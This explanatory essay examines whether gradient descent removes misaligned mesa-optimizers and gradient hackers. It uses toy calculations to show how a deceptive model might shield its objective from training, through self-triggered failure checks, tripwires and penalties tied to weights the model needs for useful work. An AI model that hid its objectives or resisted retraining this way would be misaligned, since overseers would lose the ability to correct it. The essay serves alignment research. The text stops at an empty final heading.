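# Does gradient descent remove misaligned mesa-optimizers during self-supervised training on IID data?

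## Mesa-optimizers, self-supervised training and the claim in dispute

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and changes the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the procedure that the network ends up following, and working it out from the trained parameters is slow and gives only partial results.

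Training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that objective might differ from the one the training algorithm was minimizing. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, call such a network a misaligned mesa-optimizer. Some of them think that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, would remove one on its own, at least while a model is learning to predict a fixed body of text. They argue that gradient descent traces every error to the parameters that caused it and corrects all of those parameters at once. Others argue that a mesa-optimizer can have the wrong objective and still predict the text well, which leaves gradient descent no error to correct.

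### How training changes a network

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, the usual task is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model reads the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6.

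Training a model to predict the next token is self-supervised learning, because the text supplies the labels and no human has to write them. Mathematically, it is supervised learning with the next token as the label, so arguments about supervised learning usually apply to it.

Write θ for the full list of parameters and L(θ) for the average loss over the training data. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes when one parameter moves slightly and the rest stay put. For a small change Δθ to the parameters,

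L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · Δθ

This is a first-order approximation because it uses the slope of the loss at the current point and ignores how the slope changes further away. Gradient descent takes the step Δθ = −η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate, a small positive number. To first order, no other step of the same length lowers the loss more.

Suppose a network had only two parameters and the gradient at some moment were (3, 0). With a learning rate η of 0.1, the step is (−0.3, 0). The second parameter does not change, because moving it would leave the loss unchanged to first order. This is called a zero-gradient direction, and gradient descent does not move the parameters along it. Much of the later dispute is about how many such directions a real network has and what properties of the network could vary along them.

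Backpropagation computes the gradient for all parameters in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule from the loss back through each layer of the network. Computing a billion-entry gradient one parameter at a time would be impractical. The backward pass measures how much each parameter contributed to the error, which is called credit assignment and is what admirers of gradient descent value most about it. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

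Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each example comes from the same fixed distribution and no example affects which others appear. A large collection of text, shuffled and sampled at random, is close enough. The argument relies on the fact that the model's outputs cannot change what it trains on next. A chess program that learns by playing against itself doesn't meet this condition, because its moves affect which games it learns from.

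A circuit is a set of parameters that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a passage. One parameter can belong to several circuits, and the update rule above involves only parameters and slopes, not circuits.

### Optimizers inside the optimizer

The vocabulary for this worry comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an optimizer. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are likewise the result of a search but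 don't run one themselves. A network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one with the best result would be an optimizer.

When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers. Gradient descent is the base optimizer, and the loss is its base objective. The network is the mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among outputs is the mesa-objective. (*Risks from Learned Optimization* translates *mesa* as Greek for "below", to pair with *meta*, "above".) Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever worked in training.

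On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger described inner alignment as the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the loss, and outer alignment as the problem of matching the loss to what people want. The dispute over gradient descent is only about inner alignment, and nobody in it claims that low prediction error on internet text is what humanity wants.

A mesa-optimizer can perform well in training while pursuing an objective other than the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so the agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both objectives lead to the same actions and earn the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to the wrong place. Hubinger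 and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned when its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not elsewhere. The maze agent learns by reinforcement, but the point also applies to self-supervised training, because two language models that assign the same probabilities to all the training text have the same training loss, even if their internal computations differ.

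The same paper predicts that, given enough training, a mesa-optimizer will produce outputs that score well on the base objective across the training distribution. So the people who raised the concern were worried about a mesa-optimizer that performs well for the wrong reason, not one that survives training despite performing badly.

Deceptive alignment is when a misaligned mesa-optimizer performs well in training because doing so serves its own later aims. Its outputs in training can match an aligned model's, and the difference appears only once good performance stops serving those aims.

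Gradient hacking occurs when a mesa-optimizer's computation causes gradient descent to preserve or promote its mesa-objective. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* treats the loss and the mesa-objective as functions of the network's parameters. On this view, a mesa-optimizer succeeds at gradient hacking when it has shaped the loss landscape so that lowering the loss also serves the mesa-objective.

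Deceptive alignment and gradient hacking are easy to confuse. A deceptively aligned model might well attempt gradient hacking, but it doesn't have to. Gradient hacking requires some influence over how training changes the network, whereas a deceptively aligned model might only have to keep predicting well.

People also picture mesa-optimizers differently. Hubinger and colleagues warn against imagining a mesa-optimizer as a small agent inside the network; they use the term for the network itself when it runs a search. Much of the writing on gradient hacking instead describes a bad subnetwork inside an otherwise harmless network. The difference affects how plausible removal looks, because gradient descent can weaken a separate subnetwork's connections to everything else without raising the loss. But if the network makes its good predictions by running the search, weakening the search's connections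 raises the loss.

### What Millidge claims

The researcher Beren Millidge makes the main case for removal. He published it on his blog, and a slightly revised version appeared in January 2023 as *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, from the AI safety company Conjecture. Millidge describes a gradient hacker as a malign subnetwork that steers the gradients so that the whole network moves away from minimizing the loss and towards the subnetwork's own objective.

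He thinks gradient hacking is "extremely hard" in supervised learning on IID data. He also thinks it is "probably impossible for a gradient hacker to form or be maintained" for any appreciable length of time under what he calls the platonic ideal of gradient descent, meaning the textbook algorithm without the approximations that engineers add. He supports these claims with five properties of gradient descent. The main one is that backpropagation reaches every connected parameter at once, so the hacker can't shield any part of itself.

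"Form" and "be maintained" are separate assertions, and the reasoning is nearly all about maintenance. It starts with a hacker already in place, interfering with another part of the network so that part gives an incorrect output, and then follows what the updates do. The argument depends on the output being incorrect, because the error creates the loss, and the loss creates the gradient that dismantles the hacker.

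Millidge came to this view after spending "a reasonable amount of time" trying and failing to build toy gradient hackers by hand, though he allows that this may reflect his own lack of creativity more than the difficulty of the problem. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a long online discussion with the same aim, which also found no good example but did not prove that one cannot exist.

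These failures are some evidence that gradient hackers are hard to build, because if they were easy, someone trying to build one should have succeeded. But training produces plenty of circuits that no human could have designed by hand, so the failures are only weak evidence about what a long training run can find. They also only concern gradient hackers. A misaligned mesa-optimizer that predicts well and doesn't try to influence its gradient is easy to describe, and the red-seeking agent already does the equivalent in its mazes.

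### Three claims inside one

People who say that gradient descent removes misaligned mesa-optimizers may be asserting any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

- Claim A: gradient descent removes a mesa-optimizer that raises the training loss.
- Claim B: a mesa-optimizer cannot protect itself by shaping its own gradient.
- Claim C: a misaligned mesa-optimizer that costs no training loss does not last either.

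"Removes" in claim A can cover several outcomes, because the gradient acts on a mesa-optimizer's contribution to the loss. The parameters that cause errors might shrink towards zero, the rest of the network might learn to ignore them, or the mesa-objective might shift until it stops causing errors. In the last case, an optimizer is still there. Millidge's argument doesn't count against learned search itself, since gradient descent will strengthen a search process that lowers the loss by improving predictions.

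Claim B extends A from passive defects to adversaries. Training routinely corrects circuits that merely make mistakes, but a mesa-optimizer that could represent its own training might in principle resist correction, for instance by arranging for any change to its objective to wreck the network's performance. Millidge argues for both A and B. If both are right, gradient descent will remove a mesa-optimizer that makes predictions worse, and the mesa-optimizer will be unable to prevent this.

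Claim C does not follow from A or B. A mesa-optimizer whose outputs on the training distribution are as good as an aligned model's does not raise the loss, so A does not apply to it. It also needs no protection from its gradient, so B does not apply either. Something else would have to remove it, perhaps random drift or a rule such as weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step regardless of the loss. Those mechanisms may be strong or weak, but they are different from credit assignment, so evidence that backpropagation assigns credit well is not evidence that they would remove the mesa-optimizer.

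### From gradient hackers to all mesa-optimizers

Writers tend to introduce claim C without saying so. The clearest example is a forum post by Sharmake Farah, *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, which reproduces Millidge's five properties almost word for word. Millidge described them as obstacles to a gradient hacker, but Farah presents them as defences that any misaligned mesa-optimizer would have to overcome. Farah accordingly draws a broader conclusion, that SGD is so good at credit assignment, and leaves so little slack, that inner misalignment is very hard to get.

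Farah keeps Millidge's restriction on the data, saying that the protection applies fully only to self-supervised learning on IID data, but expects SGD to remain "ridiculously good at credit assignment" in reinforcement learning too. The post contrasts SGD with evolution, using a comparison from the essayist Gwern Branwen. Evolution learns roughly like a business owner who makes millions of decisions and gets one piece of feedback at the end, whether the business went bankrupt. Backpropagation instead computes how each parameter contributed to the error. This difference gives claim A a good deal of support, but it helps claim C less, because information about which parameters contributed to an error is of no use when there was no error.

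In an exchange reproduced in Farah's post, David Xu argued that misalignment does not require a vast gap between the base optimizer and the inner one. Xu thought it happens whenever gaps appear and go uncorrected, and expected uncorrected gaps to grow as models become more capable. Farah answered that such misalignment would be "squashed out by SGD unless extreme things happen", and cited Millidge. Xu replied that the crux was whether SGD contains corrective mechanisms by default, as Farah expected and Xu did not. Neither asked whether the gap affects the training loss. Millidge's argument supports Farah if it does, but is irrelevant if it does not.

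One reader of the post objected that the whole section conflated inner misalignment with gradient hacking. Farah had written that reinforcement learning opens one new pathway to inner misalignment, and the reader proposed calling it a pathway to *gradient hacking*, since that was what the passage was about. The respondent on the thread did not concede the point, arguing that stories of danger that rest on a divergence between the base objective and the mesa-objective usually fail because SGD would optimize the mesa-optimizer away.

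Farah later conceded being overconfident and retitled the post to say that its author no longer endorsed this version, but still endorsed parts of it. This was a general concession that did not single out the step from gradient hackers to mesa-optimizers. That step holds for any divergence that produces errors on the training text, but the maze agent's preference for red produced no errors in training.

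## How gradient descent acts on a circuit that raises the loss

Suppose a language model contains a circuit, H, that sends a signal to another part of the network, X, and the signal makes X's output wrong. For example, X might identify which person a pronoun refers to, and H might push it towards the wrong person. The model then gives less probability to the actual next token, and the loss rises. The mathematics is the same whether H is a mesa-optimizer with its own objective or just a leftover from earlier in training.

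Gradient descent changes each parameter w by −η ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the entry for w in the gradient. If w lies inside H, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂x · ∂x/∂h · ∂h/∂w

where h is H's signal, x is X's output and y is the model's prediction. From right to left, the factors measure how much w affects H's signal, how much the signal affects X, how much X affects the prediction, and how much the prediction affects the loss. (In a real network each factor is a matrix, and backpropagation adds up the products for all the routes from w to the loss.)

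Every parameter along this route has a gradient of the same form, with more factors if it lies further from the loss and fewer if it lies closer. All of these products contain ∂L/∂y. When H causes an error, that factor is not zero, and the whole route can receive an update in the same step. Millidge lists five corrections that happen together:

- H's internal parameters change so that it produces less of the harmful signal.
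- The connections that carry information into H change, so H gets worse at telling when to send the signal.
- The connections from H to X weaken.
- X's own parameters change so that X responds less to whatever H sends.
- The connections from X to the output change so that X's mistakes matter less to the prediction.

In a Conjecture post, Millidge grants that a gradient hacker would be easy to build if its builder could exempt its circuitry from gradient updates, but he thinks a gradient hacker cannot shield any part of itself from them.

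The outcome need not be as destructive as the list suggests. X presumably helps on other examples, and the gradient is an average over all of them, so X's connections to the output weaken only if its mistakes outweigh its contributions. The updates also need not break H, and may instead make its signal correct.

### A circuit with two weights

Millidge describes the updates as simultaneous and independent. They are certainly simultaneous. A very small example shows how they depend on each other.

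Suppose a model would predict perfectly except that a circuit adds an error of size ab to its output on a fraction p of the training examples. The weight a could be the strength of H's internal computation, and b the strength of its connection to X. With a squared-error loss,

L = p(ab)²/2

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is pab² with respect to a and pa²b with respect to b, so each weight's slope depends on the other weight.

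Suppose that a = b = 1, the error occurs on every example (p = 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. Both slopes are then 1, so the first step lowers both weights to 0.9 and the error to 0.81. At the second step both slopes are 0.729, which lowers the weights to about 0.827 and the error to 0.684. The first-order approximation gives a drop in loss of 0.2 for the first step, but the actual drop is only 0.172, because each slope is calculated with the other weight held fixed and both weights change.

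Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved a more general version of this problem, in which the product ab has to learn some target value. Setting the target to zero gives the harmful circuit. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, the error u = ab satisfies du/dt = −2pu² when the two weights are equal. Starting from an error of 1, the solution is

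ab = 1/(1 + 2pt)

After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, t is 100. The table gives what the formula predicts for errors of different frequency.

| Fraction of examples with the error (p) | Error left after 1,000 steps | Steps needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 5,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9998 | 5,000,000 |

Small errors are also slow to correct. An error that starts at 0.01 and occurs on every example takes about 500 steps to halve, a hundred times longer than an error that starts at 1. Each further halving takes twice as many steps as the last. Correction slows down because the slope for a shrinks as b shrinks, and vice versa. If a single weight determined the error, the error would fall by a tenth at every step (for p = 1) and would be negligible after a few hundred steps.

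So gradient descent corrects frequent, large errors quickly and rare or small ones slowly. Backpropagation assigns credit correctly in every row of the table, but the slope is tiny in the lower rows because those errors hardly affect the average loss.

### What is left of the circuit

If a starts at 2 and b at 0.5, the error is again 1, but the slopes are 0.5 for a and 2 for b. One step takes a to 1.95 and b to 0.3. After 20 steps b is below 0.0001 while a is still about 1.92, so gradient descent has cut H off from X and left H's computation almost intact.

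Millidge writes that "every element of the circuit is optimized away independently", but that is wrong here. Once b is near zero, a barely affects the loss, so its slope is also near zero and it stays where it is. In Saxe and colleagues' equations, which approximate gradient descent as continuous, a² − b² never changes, so if a starts much larger than b, the circuit must end with b at zero and a still large.

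The same thing happens in less artificial networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) studies networks with common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves, at each hidden neuron, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) uses the term "conservation law" only for quantities that stay constant whatever the training data, so no error on any example can push the parameters in a direction that would change such a quantity.

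*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) points out that the finite size of real gradient steps disrupts exact conservation. In the example, the first step changes a² − b² from 3.75 to about 3.71, which is far too small a change to make the weights independent.

A disconnected circuit doesn't harm the predictions, so claim A holds if "removes" refers to the circuit's effect on the loss, but not if it means that the circuit itself is gone. This distinction would matter if the training data changed. In Saxe and colleagues' equations, b grows towards a useful value at a speed proportional to a, so a later training run in which H's signal helped could quickly reconnect the circuit.

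### Rare errors in real text

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that errors on one example in a thousand are a contrived case, or that a larger learning rate would fix them. In text, the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). A few words are therefore very common, but the many rare ones together make up a large share of the text.

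Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT2-Small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. With SGD, the loss on the rarest groups barely fell. They then reproduced the effect with images of handwritten digits. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to the ten original classes, which had about 5,000 images each. They made the new classes by copying images and stamping a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data. This happened even when every step used the whole dataset, so the problem wasn't that random batches kept missing the rare classes.

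They explain the effect with a simpler calculation than the one above. If class k has frequency π_k and its own weight, each step multiplies that weight's distance from its optimum by 1 − ηπ_k, where η is the learning rate. This factor is very close to 1 for a rare class. Raising the learning rate enough to help the rare classes would make training on the common ones unstable.

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyzes a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. When token frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to bring this model to a low error grows almost in proportion to the size of the vocabulary.

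These experiments measured how fast a network learns rare tokens, not how fast it removes a harmful circuit. The comparison is still fair because in both cases the gradient is proportional to how often the relevant inputs occur.

However, almost nobody trains a large language model with plain gradient descent. The usual choice is Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. In the GPT2-Small experiment, Adam made progress on every group of tokens. Researchers often study Adam through sign descent, a simpler optimizer that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. For Kunstner and Bach's model, the number of steps sign descent needs grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, which makes it about 100 times faster than gradient descent at common vocabulary sizes.

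Sign descent would bring the two-weight circuit's error to zero in ten steps, whether the error occurs on every example or one in a million, because each weight falls by 0.1 per step whatever the value of p. This result depends on two generous assumptions. First, each step has to use the whole dataset. With p = 0.001 and random batches of 32 examples, about 97% of batches would contain no error. Second, the faulty circuit must be the only one that uses a and b. If a common and useful computation also uses them, the sign of the total slope will usually depend on that computation rather than on the rare error.

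Millidge had already written that a gradient hacker might persist for a whole training run in a very flat region of the loss, and that better optimizers would prevent this. The results on Adam mostly support him. They also mean the lower rows of the table overstate how long a rare error would last in a modern training run, though it's hard to say by how much.

### Trades, bargains, tripwires and cliffs

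Simultaneous updating is one of five properties of gradient descent that Millidge relies on. The other four are supposed to rule out deals that a gradient hacker might offer.

Millidge says that gradient descent is maximal, meaning that it takes the direction of steepest descent. A gradient hacker therefore can't offset the harm it does in one place with an improvement somewhere else, because gradient descent will take the improvement and correct the harm as well. He also notes that gradient descent adds up the slopes from different branches of the network, and takes this to prevent such offsetting. His argument holds when the helpful and harmful computations use different weights. If they share a weight, however, adding up the slopes lets the helpful one outweigh the harmful one. Suppose that raising the weight lowers the loss at a rate of 3 through the helpful route and raises it at a rate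 of 1 through the harmful one. The total slope is −2, so gradient descent raises the weight and strengthens the harmful route too. It will still weaken any weights that only the harmful route uses, but if the two computations share nearly all their weights, training can settle on a compromise in which some of the harm remains.

Gradient descent is also stateless, meaning that each update depends only on the current parameters and batch. Whether a circuit lowered the loss a thousand steps ago, or would lower it a thousand steps from now, does not directly affect the current update. Millidge concludes that a gradient hacker cannot make up for raising the loss now by lowering it at another time. This seems right for the textbook algorithm, though momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward, is a partial exception. The past still matters through its effect on the parameters. For example,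 the circuits that start at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) make the same initial error, but training leaves them in quite different states.

The remaining two properties affect how gradient descent responds to threats. It is first-order, meaning that it uses only slopes, and infinitesimal, meaning that the slope describes an infinitely small step, however large the actual step is. If a circuit were wired so that any change to its objective would ruin the model's predictions, an optimizer that looked ahead might leave it alone. According to Millidge, gradient descent "will blithely trigger the tripwire and then optimize away the consequences", and it will just as readily step into a nearby region where the loss is sharply higher.

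This is correct for a single step, but what happens afterwards is less clear. Once the tripwire has gone off, the damage appears in the ordinary gradient, and later steps will reduce it. They could do so by dismantling the tripwire or by reversing the change that set it off. Knowing that gradient descent doesn't account for second-order effects isn't enough to tell which will happen.

Curvature affects gradient descent over many steps. On a one-dimensional loss Sx²/2, where S is the curvature, each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. For a network, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Classical theory suggests that training should fail if the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

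In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image model with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the sharpness threshold at 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to swing with growing amplitude, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below the threshold, the swings shrank, and the cycle repeated. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell over the long run.

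The explanation needs one more term of the approximation than people normally use. If the parameters are a distance x from the middle of the swing w̄, along the sharpest direction v, the gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSv + (x²/2)∇S(w̄)

As x alternates between positive and negative, the middle term cancels out. The last term doesn't, because x² is positive either way, and it pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. Gradient descent therefore responds to third derivatives, even though it computes only first derivatives.

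In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) describe the averaged path as gradient descent with infinitely small steps, constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. They derive similar descriptions for Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay).

Finite steps also matter below the threshold, though less. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) showed that gradient descent follows the slope of a slightly modified loss more closely than the slope of the original loss. In the notation used here, *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) gives the modified loss as L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². The extra term penalizes steep places. Cohen and colleagues found that this correction helps a little while training is stable and fails once the oscillations begin.

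So cliffs can influence where training goes, contrary to what Millidge's description suggests, but this probably doesn't help a gradient hacker much. A tripwire makes the loss very sensitive to small changes in the parameters, which is what high sharpness means. If a tripwire's curvature exceeded 2/η, the oscillations would tend to flatten it. This is an inference from the theory, since none of these researchers experimented on tripwires, and their mathematics is for training on the full dataset at each step. A tripwire with curvature below 2/η would not set off the oscillations.

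### Optimizers that accept any improvement

Millidge thinks gradient hackers would be much more common if people trained networks with weaker optimizers. One of his examples is the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate networks, changes them at random and copies the ones that score best. Another is Metropolis-Hastings, a sampling method that proposes a random change, accepts it if the score improves, and sometimes accepts it even if the score gets worse. Both methods score a change as a whole, so a harmful part can get through alongside a helpful one.

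Suppose the example has a third weight c, so that the loss is (ab)²/2 + c²/2. When all three weights are 1, the loss is 1. A random change that lowers c to 0.5 and raises a to 1.2 reduces the loss to 0.845, so either method would favour it, even though the circuit's error grows from 1 to 1.2. Gradient descent would instead lower all three weights.

The difference is greater in large networks. With a billion parameters, the typical correlation between a random direction and the gradient is about 0.00003, so almost all of an accepted random change has nothing to do with why it was accepted.

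Random search would also weaken a harmful circuit, because changes that weaken it improve the score and the search will accept some of them. If the random changes are very small and equally likely in every direction, the accepted changes point along the gradient of the score on average. The main effect of a weaker optimizer is that the circuit lasts longer.

Biology seems to offer a stronger case, because natural selection has produced parasitic genes. An animal normally carries two copies of each gene, and each copy has an even chance of ending up in any given sperm or egg. In meiotic drive, one copy raises its own chance of being passed on. The *t* haplotype in mice, a block of genes inherited as a unit, does this by poisoning sperm that lack it. Sperm that carry it survive but swim badly. The haplotype still spreads, at the expense of the animals that carry it.

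The *t* haplotype spreads because genes make copies of themselves, and a gene can gain copies relative to its rivals while leaving the animal worse off. Its spread doesn't result from natural selection being a sloppy optimizer that accepts any overall improvement, so it isn't a reason to expect the same from circuits in a network. Circuits do not reproduce. Each parameter has one value, no rival version competes for its place, and the loss of the whole network determines every update. A genetic algorithm that copies whole networks without mixing their parts would not produce meiotic drive either.

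The few known parasites in computer programs fit this explanation. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, developed its own problem-solving rules and scored each one's worth. One rule gained a very high score by listing itself as the discoverer of other successful rules. Eurisko credited each rule using records that the rules could change, so a rule could score well without the program performing well. Backpropagation also assigns credit to individual parts, but it computes that credit from their effect on the shared loss rather than from records that the parts can change.

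Selfish genes therefore give little reason to expect parasitic circuits that survive while raising the loss. Transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, are a closer analogy. Those that have been in a species for a long time tend to sit in regions where they do almost no harm, so there is little selection against them. Gradient descent likewise leaves a circuit in place if it doesn't raise the loss.

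## Whether a mesa-optimizer could steer or block its own updates

In the two-weight example, the harmful circuit's output did not depend on whether training had changed the circuit. A mesa-optimizer could in principle detect when an update changes its objective and make the model's predictions worse in response.

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Gradient hacking*, proposed that a deceptively aligned model could keep its mesa-objective by influencing its own updates. The idea began as a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which suggested that such a model might make itself "more brittle in the case where its objective gets changed". In the fuller version, the model checks whether its objective still meets some criterion and fails badly if it doesn't. Hubinger granted that gradient descent would probably remove the check if it were actually making the model fail, but he thought the failures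 would never happen because gradient descent would avoid changing the objective. Any change to the objective, with the other parameters held fixed, would make the model fail and so raise the loss.

The check can work without access to the training program. If a weight w multiplies an activation that always equals 1, the result is an activation equal to w, which later layers can compare with a stored value. The loss function L(θ) is fixed from the start of training, and the check only affects the values of L at nearby parameter settings.

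### Why a smooth loss has no such ridge

*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) objects that the proposal conflicts with basic calculus. If the loss is differentiable in a parameter θ that stores the objective, then for a small change δ,

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ −[L(θ − δ) − L(θ)]

To first order, if a small increase in θ raises the loss, an equally small decrease lowers it.

The penalty can still curve upwards on both sides of θ = 0. Suppose that prediction loss falls by 1 for each unit increase in θ, and the check adds a penalty of kθ²/2, so that L = −θ + kθ²/2. At θ = 0 the slope is −1 whatever k is, so the first update moves θ as far as it would have without the check. The penalty then grows until θ settles at 1/k, so with k = 100 the objective shifts by only 0.01.

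The calculus shows that the check can't hold an objective completely still against a pull, though it might hold it nearly still. The model would then fail slightly at every later step. Training also becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which limits how steep the penalty can be, so the shift has to be at least η/2.

Hubinger gave up the example. According to the same post, he said by email in November 2022 that he no longer endorsed it.

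### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo had already criticized the proposal in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*. He imagines that gradient descent is increasing a trait in a model because it improves performance, and that the model tries to stop this by failing as the trait increases.

If the model fails only above a sharp threshold, the gradient below the threshold is the same as with no penalty, so the trait keeps increasing. Updates have a finite size, so one eventually crosses the threshold. The model fails, the next update pushes the trait back, and the cycle repeats "until something else changes". If the model fails a little more with each increase, the trait settles where the loss added by a further increase balances the benefit, as in the kθ²/2 example.

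Ngo also considers a model that fails at random, with a probability that rises with the trait. In reinforcement learning, the gradient depends on the rewards the agent actually received, so the risk of failure doesn't affect the gradient until the agent first fails. The nearest equivalent in self-supervised training is a model that fails on a larger share of the examples as the trait increases. If each example has its own sharp threshold, the gradient from that example is unaffected until the trait crosses the threshold.

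A penalty that never takes effect therefore doesn't affect the gradient, while one that does take effect raises the loss, so gradient descent pushes against it. Ngo expects this to reduce either the model's commitment to failing or its ability to notice changes. But he thinks small changes might not be enough to stop gradient hacking, because many slightly different versions of an intelligent and determined agent might all agree that it is a good idea. In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022), he adds that if the decision to gradient hack comes from high-level reasoning and knowledge of the world, the parameters behind that decision may be much more robust than the ones it protects.

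Ngo also thinks gradient hacking is much harder if everything resets between episodes (runs through the task). When an agent first tries gradient hacking, its parameters are close to where they were before it tried, so gradient descent might push it back. An agent could prevent this by leaving itself messages that persist between episodes, if reading them made later versions more likely to continue gradient hacking. In next-token training on a fixed body of text, everything except the parameters resets between episodes.

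In a comment that Ngo quotes, Hubinger answered that he was mainly worried about a deceptive model with essentially perfect loss. Changing that model's objective would not improve the loss, so the model would only have to resist the training algorithm's biases and random drift. He thought failing gradually would work in that case. Ngo doubted that this case matters much, because real tasks are too complex for a model to score perfectly and trainers can keep setting harder ones.

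Hubinger's argument doesn't require perfect loss, because a model can mispredict plenty of text while the slope of the loss with respect to its objective is zero. But the penalty that protects the objective from change slowly weakens, even against pure drift. Suppose the penalty for moving the objective x away from zero is hx²/2, where h is another parameter, and random batches add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the slope for x. The slope for h is x²/2, which is positive whichever way the noise has moved x, so h can only fall. With a learning rate of 0.1, h takes about 400,000 steps to fall from 5 to 1, which is slow enough that Hubinger may be right for practical purposes.

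### How long a penalty lasts

Drift is a weak opponent, and the more important case is one where better predictions require the trait to change. "Until something else changes" could mean ten steps or ten million. A small example gives a number:

L(x, h) = −x + h·max(0, x − 1)

Raising x improves the predictions, and h is the strength of a penalty for letting x go above 1. Suppose x = 0.95, h = 5 and the learning rate is 0.1. Below the threshold, the slope of the loss is −1 for x and 0 for h, so the first step raises x to 1.05 and leaves h unchanged. Above the threshold, the slope is h − 1 = 4 for x and x − 1 = 0.05 for h, so the second step lowers x to 0.65 and h to 4.995. After four more steps x is back at 1.05, and the next step lowers h again.

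As h changes, the crossings land at different points between 1 and 1.1. The average overshoot is 0.05, which lowers h by 0.005, so it takes 800 crossings to bring h from 5 to 1. A crossing happens about once every h steps, and h averages 3 over the decline, so the decline takes about 2,400 steps. The penalty is then too weak to turn x back, and x stays above 1.

For other values the delay is roughly (h² − 1)/η² steps, where h is the starting strength.

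| Starting strength of the penalty (h) | Learning rate (η) | Steps before x passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9,900 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 240,000 |

The penalty delays the change without preventing it, but a strong enough penalty could delay it past the end of a training run. Smaller steps make the delay longer. With infinitely small steps, x would stop at exactly 1 without overshooting, so h would never fall. This is a problem for Millidge, who thinks his argument is strongest for idealized gradient descent.

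However, the example relies on a sharp corner at x = 1. With the smooth penalty h·max(0, x − 1)²/2, x settles slightly above 1, the gradient with respect to h never reaches zero, and h falls from 5 to 1 in roughly 800 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. A smaller learning rate no longer prevents this, because halving the rate only doubles the number of steps h takes to fall by the same amount. Networks with ReLUs do have corners, but most are in different places for different inputs, so averaging over many examples tends to smooth them out.

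The penalty would be permanent if h received no gradient, or if some other part of the loss held h in place. Suppose the model's useful predictions also rely on h, so that moving it away from 5 adds k(h − 5)²/2 to the loss. With k = 0.01, h falls to about 3.6 and stays there, because the two slopes balance, and x never gets past 1. Lowering h to 1 would add only 0.08 to the loss through worse predictions and would let x rise freely, but gradient descent follows only the local slope, so h never gets there. Any k above 0.008 is enough to keep x from passing 1.

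This is the simplest form of Ngo's point about robust parameters, and I think it is the most serious gap in claim B. The calculus doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer that enforces its penalty with weights the model also needs for useful computation. But in a real network the overlap may not be close enough. With billions of parameters, there will often be some direction that weakens the penalty and leaves the useful computation alone, and gradient descent will follow it.

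### The attempt to build one

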